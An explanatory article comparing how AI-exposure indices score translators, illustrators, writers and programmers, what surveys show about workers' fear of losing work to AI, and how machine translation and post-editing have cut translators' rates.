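# Why translators, illustrators, writers and programmers see the threat from AI so differently

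## How exposure to AI is scored, and how the four professions rank

Translators, illustrators, writers and programmers all sell work that generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) can now produce too. Economists have scored hundreds of occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work it could do or speed up. Translators, writers and programmers score near the top, and so do illustrators on some measures. Yet surveys find very different levels of fear in the four trades, and across the workforce fear rises only slightly with exposure. Whether the four trades really score alike depends a good deal on who does the scoring.

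Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, or that people already use it for. Researchers estimate theoretical exposure by judging what AI could do with each task, and observed exposure by counting what people use AI for at work. Neither measure is a forecast of job loss. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* in August 2026 to go with its employment projections, and included a list of things that an exposure category does not predict, among them employment, wages and the chance that employers adopt AI.

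An AI system automates a task when it does the task itself, as when a company runs a manual through a translation system and prints the output. It augments a task when it helps a worker do it, as when a translator asks a chatbot for five renderings of an idiom and picks one. Either can lead to displacement, the loss of work. If augmentation lets three translators do the work of five, a client may keep only three. Automation doesn't always reduce employment, though. *Working with AI*, by Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), gives the example of the cash machine, which took over a core task of bank tellers but led to more teller jobs, because branches became cheaper and banks opened more of them. Still, the distinction seems to matter. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in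 exposed US occupations, concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks. Most exposure scores don't distinguish automation from augmentation.

### Rating tasks: the 2023 benchmark

Nearly all of these scores start from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that breaks about 1,000 occupations into some 19,000 tasks. The best-known theoretical score built on it comes from researchers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the University of Pennsylvania. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, put one question to each task: would a large language model, the kind of text model behind a chatbot, cut the time a worker needs by at least half, with no loss of quality? "No loss" meant that the person receiving the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. The raters then gave the task one of these labels:

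- **E0, no exposure.** The model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- **E1, direct exposure.** The model alone, used through ChatGPT or a similar page, halves the time.
- **E2, exposure with added software.** The model alone would not halve the time, but software built on top of it could.

Raters marked image capabilities, including image generation, separately as E3 to make labelling easier, but the researchers merged E3 into E2 for every calculation.

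Both people and GPT-4 rated exposure to AI. The human raters were the researchers and a group of contractors experienced in reviewing OpenAI's model outputs. They mostly rated O\*NET's generic work activities, usually without seeing which occupation an activity belonged to. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated every pairing of task and occupation.

From the labels the researchers computed three scores for each occupation, which differ only in the credit they give to E2:

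- α (alpha) = share of tasks labelled E1
- β (beta) = share labelled E1 + 0.5 × share labelled E2
- ζ (zeta) = share labelled E1 + share labelled E2

If an occupation has 20 tasks, of which 10 are directly exposed, 6 are exposed only with added software and 4 are unexposed, then α is 10/20 (0.50), β is (10 + 3)/20 (0.65) and ζ is 16/20 (0.80). Eloundou and colleagues treat α as a lower bound, ζ as an upper bound and β as their main score. In some analyses, they give double weight to the tasks that O\*NET calls "core". If the 4 unexposed tasks in the example were the only core ones, the total weight would rise from 20 to 24 and β would drop by a sixth, to 13/24 (0.54), even though the task labels stayed the same.

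On the human ratings, with all tasks weighted equally, interpreters and translators have the highest α of any occupation, at 76.5%, and a β of 82.4%. Writers and authors have almost the same β, the main score, at 82.5%, and a ζ of 100%. Because β is the midpoint of α and ζ, the translators' ζ is about 88% and the writers' α is 65%. A plain chatbot can therefore already help with most of a translator's tasks and about two thirds of a writer's. The raters thought that further software could help with all the rest of the writer's tasks.

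Programmers are not among the five highest occupations on the human α or β, so their β is at most 77.8%. But when Eloundou and colleagues regressed exposure on the skills that occupations require, programming had the strongest link to exposure of any skill. With other skills held fixed, α is 0.64 higher in an occupation where programming matters most than in one where it is irrelevant. The equivalent difference for writing is 0.37.

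These scores may not be reliable to the second digit. The human raters knew language models well but knew little about most of the occupations, and they were judging the tools of early 2023, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5. They and GPT-4 gave the same answer on direct exposure 81% of the time, but the correlation between their ratings was only 0.22. About 85% of tasks are not directly exposed, so two raters who both usually answer "no" will agree often without agreeing on which tasks deserve a "yes". On β the correlation rises to 0.59.

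### Counting what people use AI for

People may not use AI for a task it could speed up, because of legal limits, missing software or the need for a human check. Eloundou and colleagues rate authorising drug refills as fully exposed, for example, but Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has not seen anyone use Claude for it. In March 2026 Anthropic therefore published a measure of observed exposure based on its own records.

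Each task scores zero unless it passes two tests: there must be at least 100 observations of people using Claude for it at work, and Eloundou and colleagues must have rated it as exposed, with or without added software. A task that passes scores between 0.5, if the use is wholly augmentation, and 1, if it is fully automated. The occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the share of working time each task takes. In the 20-task example, 16 tasks pass the second test. Suppose that 8 of them also pass the first, 4 with fully automated use and 4 with only augmentation, and that all tasks take equal time. The score is (4 × 1 + 4 × 0.5)/20, or 0.30, less than half of the theoretical β of 0.65.

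Computer programmers rank highest of all occupations on this measure, at 75%. Customer service representatives come next, and data entry keyers score 67%. Even in computer and mathematical occupations as a group, where language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, the observed figure was 33%.

Of the four measures here, only Anthropic's builds the difference between automation and augmentation into the score. It also has some support from BLS projections, which show growth 0.6 points lower for occupations with 10 points more observed exposure. The relationship is slight, but the 2023 β on its own does not show it at all. The measure's weakness is that its records come from one company's customers, who write a great deal of code, so programmers' high score partly reflects who buys Claude. The measure also depends on the 2023 ratings through its second test, so a task that raters wrongly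 dismissed in 2023 can never score, however often people now use Claude for it. This is probably a minor problem, since only 3% of Claude use falls on tasks rated zero.

Tomlinson and colleagues used data from a different company, Microsoft. They analysed 200,000 anonymised US conversations with its free chatbot, Bing Copilot, from January to September 2024. Half were a random sample, and the rest were conversations in which the user had clicked a thumbs up or down. A language model matched each conversation to activities on O\*NET's list of 332 broad work activities, once for what the user was trying to do and once for what the chatbot did. If someone asks how to fix a computer fault, the user's goal is resolving computer problems and the chatbot's action is advising others on technology. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities did not overlap at all.

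An activity counts towards an occupation's "AI applicability score" only if it makes up at least 0.05% of all the activity in the sample. For each activity that counts, the researchers multiply three numbers: how often Copilot completed the task, how often it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and how important the activity is to the occupation. They add up the products separately for user goals and chatbot actions, then average the two sums. For example, if an activity carries 60% of an occupation's weight, and Copilot completes it 80% of the time and can handle at least a moderate part of it half the time, it contributes 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.24. If the remaining 40% of the work falls below the 0.05% threshold, the occupation's score is 0.24. This method produces low scores, so only the order of the occupations means much.

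Interpreters and translators are among the ten highest-scoring occupations, as are writers and authors. The average score is 0.38 for media and communication workers, a group that includes both trades, 0.29 for computer occupations and 0.20 for art and design workers. The groups also differ slightly in the split between user goals and chatbot actions. Media occupations lean towards chatbot actions, where the chatbot tends to do the activity itself, while computer occupations lean towards user goals, where people do the activity with the chatbot's help. Tomlinson and colleagues call it a mistake to infer job losses from the first pattern, which can be read as automation, or raises from the second, which can be read as augmentation. Researchers at the Chicago Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, found that the occupations with the highest applicability scores grew overall between 2019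 and 2024.

Logs of this kind show that someone used AI for an activity, but BLS points out that they do not show whether that person works in the occupation. So a tourist who has Copilot translate a menu can add to the translators' score, and an accountant who asks Claude for a script can add to the programmers' score.

### The International Labour Organization's index

The fourth measure is based on workers' own ratings. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, built its 2025 index with a Polish research institute. *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which 1,640 people employed in Poland rated tasks from their own broad field of work, from 0 (generative AI has no potential to automate this) to 100 (full potential). They gave 52,558 ratings of 2,861 tasks. Experts reviewed a sample, and two language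 models reconciled the experts' scores with the workers'. A model given the reconciled scores as examples then predicted scores for every task in the ILO's international classification of occupations. People settled the hardest cases by discussion.

An occupation's score is the plain average of its task scores, which range from 0 to 1. Gmyrek and colleagues also report how much the task scores vary and sort exposed occupations into four "gradients". Gradient 4, the highest, requires an average of at least 0.6 and consistently high scores across tasks. Gradient 3 covers averages from 0.5 up to 0.6.

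The slider question is about automation, while the 2023 rubric is about time saved, so scores on one scale cannot be converted to the other. The ILO's occupational classification also does not record how often workers do each task, so a rare task counts as much as a daily one. Still, the ILO measure is the only one of the four that started from ratings by people doing the work, and the only one not based on American job descriptions.

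Translators, interpreters and other linguists score 0.59, just short of the top band. Applications programmers score 0.57, authors 0.55 and software developers 0.53. All four groups are in gradient 3. Scores for several highly digital occupations, including web and media developers and software jobs, have risen since the ILO's 2023 index. Gmyrek and colleagues attribute the rise to models that now handle images, audio and video and can carry out several steps on their own.

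### The four trades side by side

| | Eloundou and colleagues, human ratings, 2023 | Anthropic, observed exposure, 2026 | Tomlinson and colleagues, applicability, 2024 data | Gmyrek and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | α 76.5%, β 82.4% | below 75% | in the top ten; group average 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Writers | α 65%, β 82.5%, ζ 100% | below 75% | in the top ten; group average 0.38 | 0.55 |
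| Programmers | β at most 77.8% | 75%, the highest of all | group average 0.29 | 0.57 (applications programmers), 0.53 (software developers) |
| Illustrators | not scored separately | not scored separately | not scored separately; art and design average 0.20 | not scored separately; graphic designers 0.49, visual artists 0.21 |

Translators, writers and programmers have fairly similar exposure to AI. Their scores on the ILO index are within 0.06 of each other, which is less than the typical spread between tasks within any one of these occupations (0.07 to 0.11). *Who is Afraid of AI?* (Engberg, Görg and colleagues, 2026), which uses a different method, also groups software developers and translators together as typical of highly exposed work, because both jobs are cognitive, involve little physical effort and need little face-to-face contact.

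The measures based on observed use, however, rank the professions in different orders. Programmers rank highest in Claude's usage data, while media workers rank clearly above computer workers in Copilot's. Tomlinson and colleagues note that Claude use skews towards coding and mathematics and that ChatGPT use contains more writing, so much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in who uses each product. The Copilot conversations also ended in September 2024, before coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps on their own) became common. Tomlinson and colleagues identify such software as an important advance since their data was collected, so the programmers' score of 0.29 from that year is weak evidence of their exposure in 2026.

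### Why illustrators look safe

The illustrators' row has no number of its own in any column, partly because the US occupational classification has no separate entry for illustrators. It puts them in "Fine Artists, Including Painters, Sculptors, and Illustrators", and O\*NET OnLine's *Tools & Technology* page lists angle grinders, blow torches and clay cutters among that group's equipment. Any score that averages over the group's tasks therefore mixes drawing book covers on a tablet with welding.

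The other reason is that most of the scores measure exposure to text models. BLS combined five exposure measures for its categories, including the three American ones above, and notes as a limitation that most of its sources leave out image and video generation. The 2023 rubric does count image generators, but only as added software. If an image generator could halve the time an illustrator spends on every task, the illustrator would score 0 on α, 0.5 on β and 1 on ζ, and so would look completely safe, middling or completely exposed depending on the column. Graphic designers, who do related work, are on the researchers' own list of occupations whose exposure scores vary most.

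Tomlinson and colleagues found that image generation was one of the things Copilot did worst in 2024. Their formula multiplies by success, so poor images lower illustrators' exposure scores. This fairly reflected one chatbot at the time, but it is a poor guide to what a publisher can get from a dedicated image generator today.

Visual artists score 0.21 on the ILO's index, which Gmyrek and colleagues class as "not exposed", even though the ILO explicitly told its survey respondents that generative AI can make images. Sheet metal workers have the same score. Graphic and multimedia designers score 0.49, which is 0.01 short of gradient 3. An illustrator's work is plausibly closer to a designer's than to a sculptor's, but the index does not settle which score fits illustrators better. *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, written by Makridis for the polling company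 Gallup, reports a similar range from a separate index of exposure to language models: about 0.54 for special effects artists and animators, 0.50 for art directors and 0.27 for craft artists.

The economists Felten, Raj and Seamans produced a separate score for image generation. Their original method, as BLS describes it, takes ten applications of AI and asks survey respondents whether each is related to the abilities that jobs require. Gmyrek and colleagues judged that the 2023 update for generative AI did not shift occupations' exposure much. Even a perfect image score would not isolate illustrators, because American data group them with painters and sculptors. The claim that illustrators are as exposed as translators is plausible, but the scores neither confirm nor refute it, because illustrators score near 0.2 if classed with artists and near 0.5 if classed with designers.

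### How far the rater decides the result

Language models now do much of the rating, so researchers have begun to ask how the choice of model affects the scores. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) gave nine models from three vendors the same instructions and the same 1,100 items, each a work task set in one of 25 British occupational groups. They weighted the answers by how important workers said each task was in their own jobs. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending only on the model.

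The order of jobs varied much less between raters. Between any two of the nine, rank correlations (1 means an identical order) ran from 0.74 to 0.92. The order can hold while the scores differ because a strict rater lowers every score together. A rater that gives translators 0.45 and cooks 0.10 ranks them in the same order as one that gives them 0.75 and 0.20, but only the second puts translators over the line. Running the same model again changed the ratings little, but moving to a newer version from the same company changed them as much as switching companies did. A score that rises between two editions may therefore reflect a new rater and no change in the work. Henseke and colleagues respond by using only ranks in their own analyses, and BLS likewise turns every source into percentile ranks before combining them.

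The top ranks also differ between the human and GPT-4 scores. In the 2023 study, translators and writers are among the five highest occupations on the human β. The top five on GPT-4's β are instead mathematicians, blockchain engineers, court reporters, proofreaders and correspondence clerks.

The credit given to E2 tasks, which need software nobody has yet built, matters as much as the rater. The 2023 β gives them half credit. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) rebuilt the index with seven newer models and a 2026 rubric that assumes a chatbot can browse the web and work in ordinary office software. They found that most of the gap between their labels and the 2023 ones lay in E2 tasks. Once fitted to records of Claude use, their index counts fewer exposed workers than the 2023 benchmark if E2 tasks get half credit, and more if they get none. They argue that no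 data can settle the right weight, because it depends on how much unrealised potential one wants to call exposure today.

The same choice about how much credit to give software-dependent tasks changes the order of translators and writers in the 2023 human ratings. With no credit, translators score 76.5% and writers 65%. At half credit they are level. At full credit, writers score 100% and translators about 88%. Defensible versions of the score can therefore support the claim that translators have more to fear than writers, or the reverse.

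The scores are still useful. The Copilot scores, which come from usage, and the 2023 ratings, which come from judgement, correlate at 0.73 across occupations. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, used a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, 12% of whom used generative AI for their job, and found that occupational exposure strongly predicted use. The link was stronger for workers with a university-level education, with more abstract work, or with a say in how their workplace makes decisions.

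## What workers say about the threat, and how closely it follows exposure

Surveys about AI and work may ask about people's own job, their own income, their occupation, or jobs in general. Questions about someone's own job or income measure perceived threat, meaning that person's belief that AI will take or shrink their work. Questions about jobs in general measure society-wide worry, which is usually much higher. Levels of fear in two professions are comparable only if the surveys asked about the same thing.

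### How the answers differ by question

Gallup asks employed Americans whether they worry that technology will make their own job obsolete in the near future. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported in September 2026 that 27% did, up seven points from a year earlier. The figure was 22% in August 2023, when Gallup (2023) found that similar shares worried about a wage cut (24%) or a layoff (20%).

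The question asks about technology rather than AI, so a warehouse worker who is thinking of robots counts as worried too. The sample is also small, since only 507 of the people Gallup phoned in August 2026 had jobs, and Gallup's *Work and Education* (2026) gives a margin of error of ±5 points even for a sample of 600 adults. Some of the seven-point rise could be noise, though other surveys also found increases. In a separate Gallup survey from February 2026, 18% of US workers thought technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025, according to LatestLY's *AI adoption in American workplaces increases amid growing concerns over job displacement* (2026). The Boston Fed's *AI-related job-loss fears up sharply, more workers expect to save less* (2026) reports that fear of losing a job to AI also rose between December 2024 and December 2025 in a national survey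 of household heads. The 27% and the 18% are compatible, since people can worry about something they think is unlikely.

For freelancers, it is more useful to ask about income than job loss, because a self-employed illustrator who loses half her commissions is still an illustrator and has no employer to lay her off. Gallup's closest question is about worry over wage cuts, and it doesn't mention technology. Authors' organisations have asked directly about AI and income, and their figures are far higher than Gallup's.

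Few surveys ask people about the threat to their occupation as a whole, so the closest substitute is a question about colleagues. For its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), Anthropic asked roughly 9,700 Claude users how likely it was that they, a peer, a junior colleague and a senior colleague would lose a job they wanted to keep in the next 12 months. Only 10% rated their own job loss as likely or very likely. Respondents worried more about other people, and over a third put a junior colleague's risk above 60%. Of the 10% who expected to lose their own job, 38% gave AI as the reason, which is about 4% of all respondents.

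People are most likely to see a threat from AI when surveys ask about jobs in general. In June 2026, 71% of US adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that AI would lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while 5% expected more jobs. The share expecting fewer jobs rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%, according to Pew's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). In a 2026 poll by Bentley University and Gallup, nearly eight in ten respondents expected AI to reduce US jobs within a decade, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

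These numbers differ from the own-job numbers partly because the time horizon is 20 years in one survey and one year in another, and partly because retired people also answer the general questions. But people also seem to expect better for themselves than for everyone else. In February 2026, Pew asked the same adults how AI would affect society and how it would affect them personally. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 40% expected a negative effect on society and 31% a negative effect on themselves, while 16% expected a positive effect on society and 23% on themselves.

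### Fear rises a little with exposure

The most detailed evidence on workers' fear for their own jobs comes from *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026), which also compares that fear with what had happened to employment. The paper uses an online survey of about 25,100 people in the US, conducted in six quarterly waves from December 2024 to March 2026. About 7,500 of them used generative AI at work. For the key question, respondents estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, that they would lose their job due to generative AI in the next two years.

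The first wave did not include this question, and the next four asked it only of people who used AI at work. Only the March 2026 wave also asked non-users who had heard of generative AI. If fear was rising across these waves and the users' average includes the earlier ones, the survey understates how much more worried users are than non-users.

Respondents put their own risk at 20% on average, with users averaging 25% and non-users 18%. Non-users' answers varied widely, with 53% putting their risk below 5%. The other 47% must therefore average between 33% and 38% to bring the group's average to 18%.

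These estimates are probably not good forecasts. In a 2024 survey by the New York Fed, workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason over the next 12 months at 13% on average. If that rate held for two years, the chance would be about 24%, so a 20% chance of losing a job to AI alone would account for more than four fifths of expected job loss. The two surveys used different samples in different years, but it seems likely that people who type in a probability are partly expressing worry.

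Hartley and colleagues then split workers by their occupation's 2023 β score, the main exposure score from Eloundou and colleagues. The more exposed workers put their risk at 21% on average, and the less exposed at 16%. The difference is small, and many workers in each group are not afraid at all.

Among people who use AI, perceived risk is also 3.2 points higher for each extra ten hours of use a week, holding occupational group, age, gender, race and education fixed. The median user reports five hours a week, so someone who uses AI for 25 hours would rate their risk about six points higher than the median user does.

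Hartley and colleagues also asked what people used AI for. They split users at the median level of fear and compared which of 35 listed tasks each half had ticked.

| Task done with AI at work | Users with above-median fear | Users with below-median fear |
|---|---|---|
| Technology design | 18.9% | 12.9% |
| Speaking | 13.4% | 8.7% |
| Mathematics | 14.3% | 10.1% |
| Programming | 16.9% | 12.8% |
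| Critical thinking | 22.6% | 23.9% |
| Learning strategies | 17.3% | 21.3% |
| Writing | 33.9% | 48.5% |

The economists' explanation is that people learn what AI can replace by using it. Someone who gets help with a draft sees their own work go faster, while a programmer who watches AI write working code sees it do the core of the job. This is plausible, but the survey compares different workers rather than following the same ones over time. Workers who already fear for their jobs may use AI more to keep up, and companies that push AI hardest may also be cutting staff.

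The occupations that most often use AI for writing include lawyers, secretaries, estate agents and education administrators, who write a great deal but few of whom sell text, so the table also doesn't show that professional writers feel safe. AI that drafts a brochure takes over the product a copywriter sells, rather than a chore such as a lawyer's letter. Marketing agents, who are also on that list, put their risk at 38%, though the sample contains only 14 of them.

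The result for programming is also weaker than it looks. Software developers, web developers and programmers who used AI put their own risk at 26.4% on average, barely above the 25% for all users. That average comes from nearly 130 people, 56% of the 228 in the sample who hold these jobs. Hartley and colleagues give no separate figures for translators, authors or illustrators.

### Whether layoffs match the fear

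Hartley and colleagues tested whether the fears had come true by comparing how more and less exposed occupations changed after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a method called difference-in-differences. They sorted jobs into 85 groups, gave each group its β score, and tracked online job postings and the share of workers who moved from employment into unemployment each month. If AI were destroying jobs, postings should have fallen most, and moves into unemployment risen most, in the groups with the highest β. To make the results easier to read, they then converted β into the share of workers they would expect to use AI in each group.

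For every ten extra points of predicted AI use, job postings fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations, and the share of workers becoming unemployed each month rose by 0.14 percentage points. Neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero. The margin of error excludes falls in postings of more than about 8% and rises in the share becoming unemployed of more than about 0.37 points. The test therefore rules out mass layoffs but not a serious increase in job losses, since only about 1.1% of workers become unemployed in a given month and a rise of 0.37 points would mean a third more.

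When Hartley and colleagues replaced β with Anthropic's observed exposure, they did find a statistically significant decline in postings, of 11% for every ten points of predicted AI use. They give this result little weight because companies that are already cutting costs may push their staff to use AI, which would make AI use look like the cause of cuts that were coming anyway. That worry is reasonable, but their postings data stop in February 2025, before coding agents came into wide use, so their main result is weak evidence about programmers' prospects in late 2026.

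The test also fits some professions better than others. A freelance translator whose clients switch to machine translation loses income, but no job vacancy disappears, and she still counts as employed as long as she has some paid work. Hartley and colleagues leave open whether workers are correctly predicting future losses or misreading their own experience with the technology.

### What Claude users said about their own jobs

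Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) compares fear with observed exposure rather than with β. In December 2025 an automated interviewer asked 80,508 Claude users open-ended questions about their hopes and fears for AI, but did not ask directly whether their jobs were at risk. Anthropic used Claude to infer each person's occupation from their answers and flag anyone who indicated that AI was already replacing or substantially reducing their role, or was likely to do so soon. It then plotted the share of flagged people in each occupation against that occupation's observed exposure.

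For every 10 points of exposure, the share who felt threatened rose by 1.3 points. The predicted difference in fear between two occupations is therefore 0.13 times the difference in their exposure:

- Programmers have an observed exposure of 75%. Compared with an occupation at 25%, the gap is 50 points, which predicts a difference in fear of 0.13 × 50, or 6.5 points.
- Compared with an occupation in which nobody uses Claude for work, the gap is 75 points, which predicts just under 10 points.

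Anthropic also reports that people in the most exposed quarter raised the worry three times as often as people in the least exposed quarter. This is consistent with the weaker-sounding result above because few people raised the worry at all. If, to use invented figures, 4% of the least exposed quarter and 12% of the most exposed quarter had mentioned it, the second share would be three times the first but only 8 points higher. A direct question would probably lead more people to report the worry, and the line might then be steeper. But Hartley and colleagues did ask directly, and they found a gap of only five points between the more and less exposed workers.

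Fear also had a U-shaped relationship with how much AI had sped up people's work. Among people AI had not slowed down, fear rose with the speedup, but people who said AI had slowed them down felt threatened too. Some of them were artists and writers who found AI too rigid to help with their own work but still expected its spread to make work harder to find. So people can feel threatened because AI is good at their job, or because they expect clients to buy AI output whether or not it is good. An exposure score reflects the first reason far better than the second.

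Early-career respondents were much more likely than senior ones to feel threatened. This fits the fall in employment that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found among young workers in exposed occupations. Anthropic could infer career stage for only about half of the respondents.

Anthropic lists most of the study's limits itself. The respondents were volunteers with personal Claude accounts, so the study leaves out non-users and people who use Claude only through an employer. Because the questions were open-ended, someone who feared for their job but talked about something else was counted as unafraid. Respondents' occupations were inferred, and some may be wrong. Anthropic also sells the product it was asking about, built the exposure measure from its own records, and used its own model to score the answers. These limits don't make the link between exposure and fear spurious, and the independent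 survey by Hartley and colleagues found a link in the same direction, but the exact slope is less reliable.

In the June 2026 survey, which did include direct questions, people who delegated more whole tasks to Claude were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. Anthropic could not rule out that enthusiasts are more willing to delegate, although controlling for how long people had used Claude barely changed the result. The sample was also unusual, since about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, 23% worked in management, and only 12% were women. Heavy use therefore goes with more fear in one survey but, when it involves delegating whole tasks, with more optimism in this one. It is not yet clear which pattern holds for programmers who delegate most of their coding to an agent.

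### Why non-users can look more worried than users

Hartley and colleagues found that people who used AI at work put their risk higher than people who did not, but a second Anthropic survey appears to show the reverse. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published the first results of its Public Record, a survey of 51,993 Americans that the polling company YouGov carried out in November and December 2025. Job loss was the most common fear, at 64%. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who didn't use AI at all.

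The two surveys asked about different things. YouGov's respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms from AI, including job loss, misinformation and surveillance, flagged the ones that concerned them, and rated their worry about each on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried", and sums up the job-loss result as worry that "AI will displace jobs". YouGov's survey was open to anyone aged 16 or over, including people without a job, so the 64% would include a retired teacher who worries about her grandchildren's prospects.

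The Public Record measures worry about society as a whole, while Hartley and colleagues measure perceived threat to people's own jobs. A lorry driver who never uses AI can easily believe that it will put many people out of work but not him. A programmer who uses it all day may be less worried about the economy and more worried about her own job. Worry about one's own job is the relevant measure for comparing professions, and AI users worry more about theirs than non-users do.

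Differences in experience with AI may not explain all of the contrast. Anthropic suggests that experience with AI builds skills or reveals the technology's limits, either of which could ease people's worries. But people can also dislike AI before they use it. Fortune's *Why are workers resisting AI* (2026), an Associated Press report on Gallup polling from February 2026, notes that many workers who don't use AI prefer to work without it, object to it on ethical grounds or worry about data privacy. They would probably say they were worried about job loss whatever their own experience with AI.

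Postgraduates were nearly ten points more worried about job loss than people with a high school education or less, and Hartley and colleagues found that more educated people use AI much more at work. If worry and use both rise with education, the gap in worry between users and non-users with the same education is probably wider than 16 points.

Frequent users are also divided. A May 2026 poll (CNBC, 2026) found that 24% of workers who used AI daily or weekly felt less secure in their jobs because of it, while 27% felt more secure. Among all workers, 19% felt less secure. Differences between industries were larger, with 37% of technology workers feeling less secure, compared with 9% in construction and the skilled trades. That gap is much larger than Anthropic's slope would predict from exposure alone, though someone can feel a little less secure without expecting to lose their job.

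### Translators, illustrators and writers in January 2024

None of these surveys is large enough, or detailed enough about occupations, to compare the four professions directly. One older survey did put the same questions to translators, illustrators and writers. The Society of Authors, a British trade union for authors, illustrators and translators, surveyed its 12,500 members and other authors in January 2024 and received 787 responses. The results, as given in the European Writers' Council's *A third of translators and quarter of illustrators losing work to AI* (2024), were:

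| January 2024 | Translators | Illustrators | Fiction writers | Non-fiction writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have used generative AI in their work | 37% | 12% | 20% | 25% |
| Used it because a publisher or client asked | 8% | 5% | not given | not given |
| Have already lost work to generative AI | 36% | 26% | not given | not given |
| Say their income has fallen because of it | 43% | 37% | not given | not given |
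| Expect it to harm their future income | 77% | 78% | 65% | 57% |

Only the bottom row measures perceived threat. The two rows above it measure harm that respondents said had already happened. In both trades, far more people expected harm than had experienced it.

Illustrators and translators were equally fearful, although translators were three times as likely to have used generative AI. The illustrators' fear therefore can't have come mainly from trying the tools, the explanation Hartley and colleagues give for fear among American workers. Illustrators resemble the artists in Anthropic's interviews, who disliked the tools but still feared their effect on the market.

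Exposure scores don't predict which trades fear AI most. Translators and authors are nearly level on the ILO's 2025 index, but translators were 12 percentage points more likely than fiction writers to expect harm and 20 points more likely than non-fiction writers. Visual artists score far lower, yet illustrators feared AI as much as translators did. Illustrators would still score below authors if they were classed with graphic designers. Lost work may explain the ranking better, since translators and illustrators had already lost a good deal of it, but the Society's data lacks the matching figures for writers needed to test this.

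The survey has weaknesses. At most about 6% of members replied, fewer if some responses came from non-members, and people who had lost work had more reason to reply. The question about future income covers anything from a small drop to the end of a career, so the 77% for translators is not comparable with Gallup's 27%. The survey also left out programmers.

The figures are now almost three years old and describe the tools and clients of that time, but people still cite them as if they were current. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework* covers a later report by British trade associations that gives the same 43% and 37% for lost earnings, and 36% and 26% for lost commissions. *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI* (Liang, Barrington and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer survey that gave Australian authors and illustrators the same questionnaire.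 Most of them thought AI could displace the work they earn their income from.

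## Translators and machine translation

Translators faced machine competition years before illustrators, writers or programmers did, so their trade has the longest record to check fears about AI against. Google Translate launched in 2006 and became a phone app in 2010. The transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT, was first used for machine translation, at Google in 2017, as Lee noted in *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*.

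### From translation memory to post-editing

Most commercial translation passes through an agency, which takes a document from a client and sends it to a freelancer. Software first cuts the text into segments, usually sentences, and looks each one up in a translation memory, a database of previously translated sentences and their translations. If a safety warning also appeared in last year's manual, the software retrieves the old translation. Agencies commonly pay a reduced rate for a segment that resembles a stored one, and little or nothing for an exact repeat.

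Agencies now often use machine translation for text that translators used to translate from scratch at the full rate. They then pay the translator to correct the output, which is called post-editing. *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a 2026 Financial Times newsletter, quotes a translator of legal, financial and academic texts who said that agencies in her field cut their rates per word by about 50% when they introduced post-editing. Some companies are satisfied enough with the raw output to skip the human check, in which case the translator earns nothing.

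It is hard to say how much translation work has moved to post-editing. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026) covers a June 2026 talk in which Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing, said that nearly 30% of translation jobs in China are now done with no human involvement and about 40% are post-edited. In a British survey published in 2025, post-editing made up 23.5% of the average translator's work, though for nearly a fifth of respondents it was more than half. The Chinese figures count jobs and the British ones describe individual translators' workloads, so they don't necessarily conflict.

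### The same episode at two prices

Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television programmes from English into Czech, told the Financial Times that one big agency used to pay $5 per minute of video and cut the rate to $1.50 when it moved to post-editing. At those rates, a translator earns $225 for subtitling a 45-minute episode from scratch and $67.50 for post-editing it. The translator's hourly earnings after the switch depend on how much time the machine draft saves.

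| Way of working | Hours | Fee | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 9 | $225 | $25 |
| Post-editing, no time saved | 9 | $67.50 | $7.50 |
| Post-editing, twice as fast | 4.5 | $67.50 | $15 |
| Post-editing, 3.3 times as fast | 2.7 | $67.50 | $25 |

The translator breaks even when speed rises by a factor of the old rate divided by the new one, here 5/1.50, or about 3.3. After a 50% rate cut, the translator has to work twice as fast to break even.

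Agencies can point to evidence that the machine drafts need little correction. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) tested post-editing on specialised texts and measured the effort with HTER, the number of edits needed to turn the machine's version into the corrected one, relative to the length of the text. Translators averaged 8.0, or roughly 20 edits in a 250-word abstract. But a second group of post-editors, experts in language technology, scored more than 10 points higher, possibly because translators know the post-editing guidelines and follow them. The translators' low score may therefore partly reflect their restraint in editing, not just the quality of the drafts.

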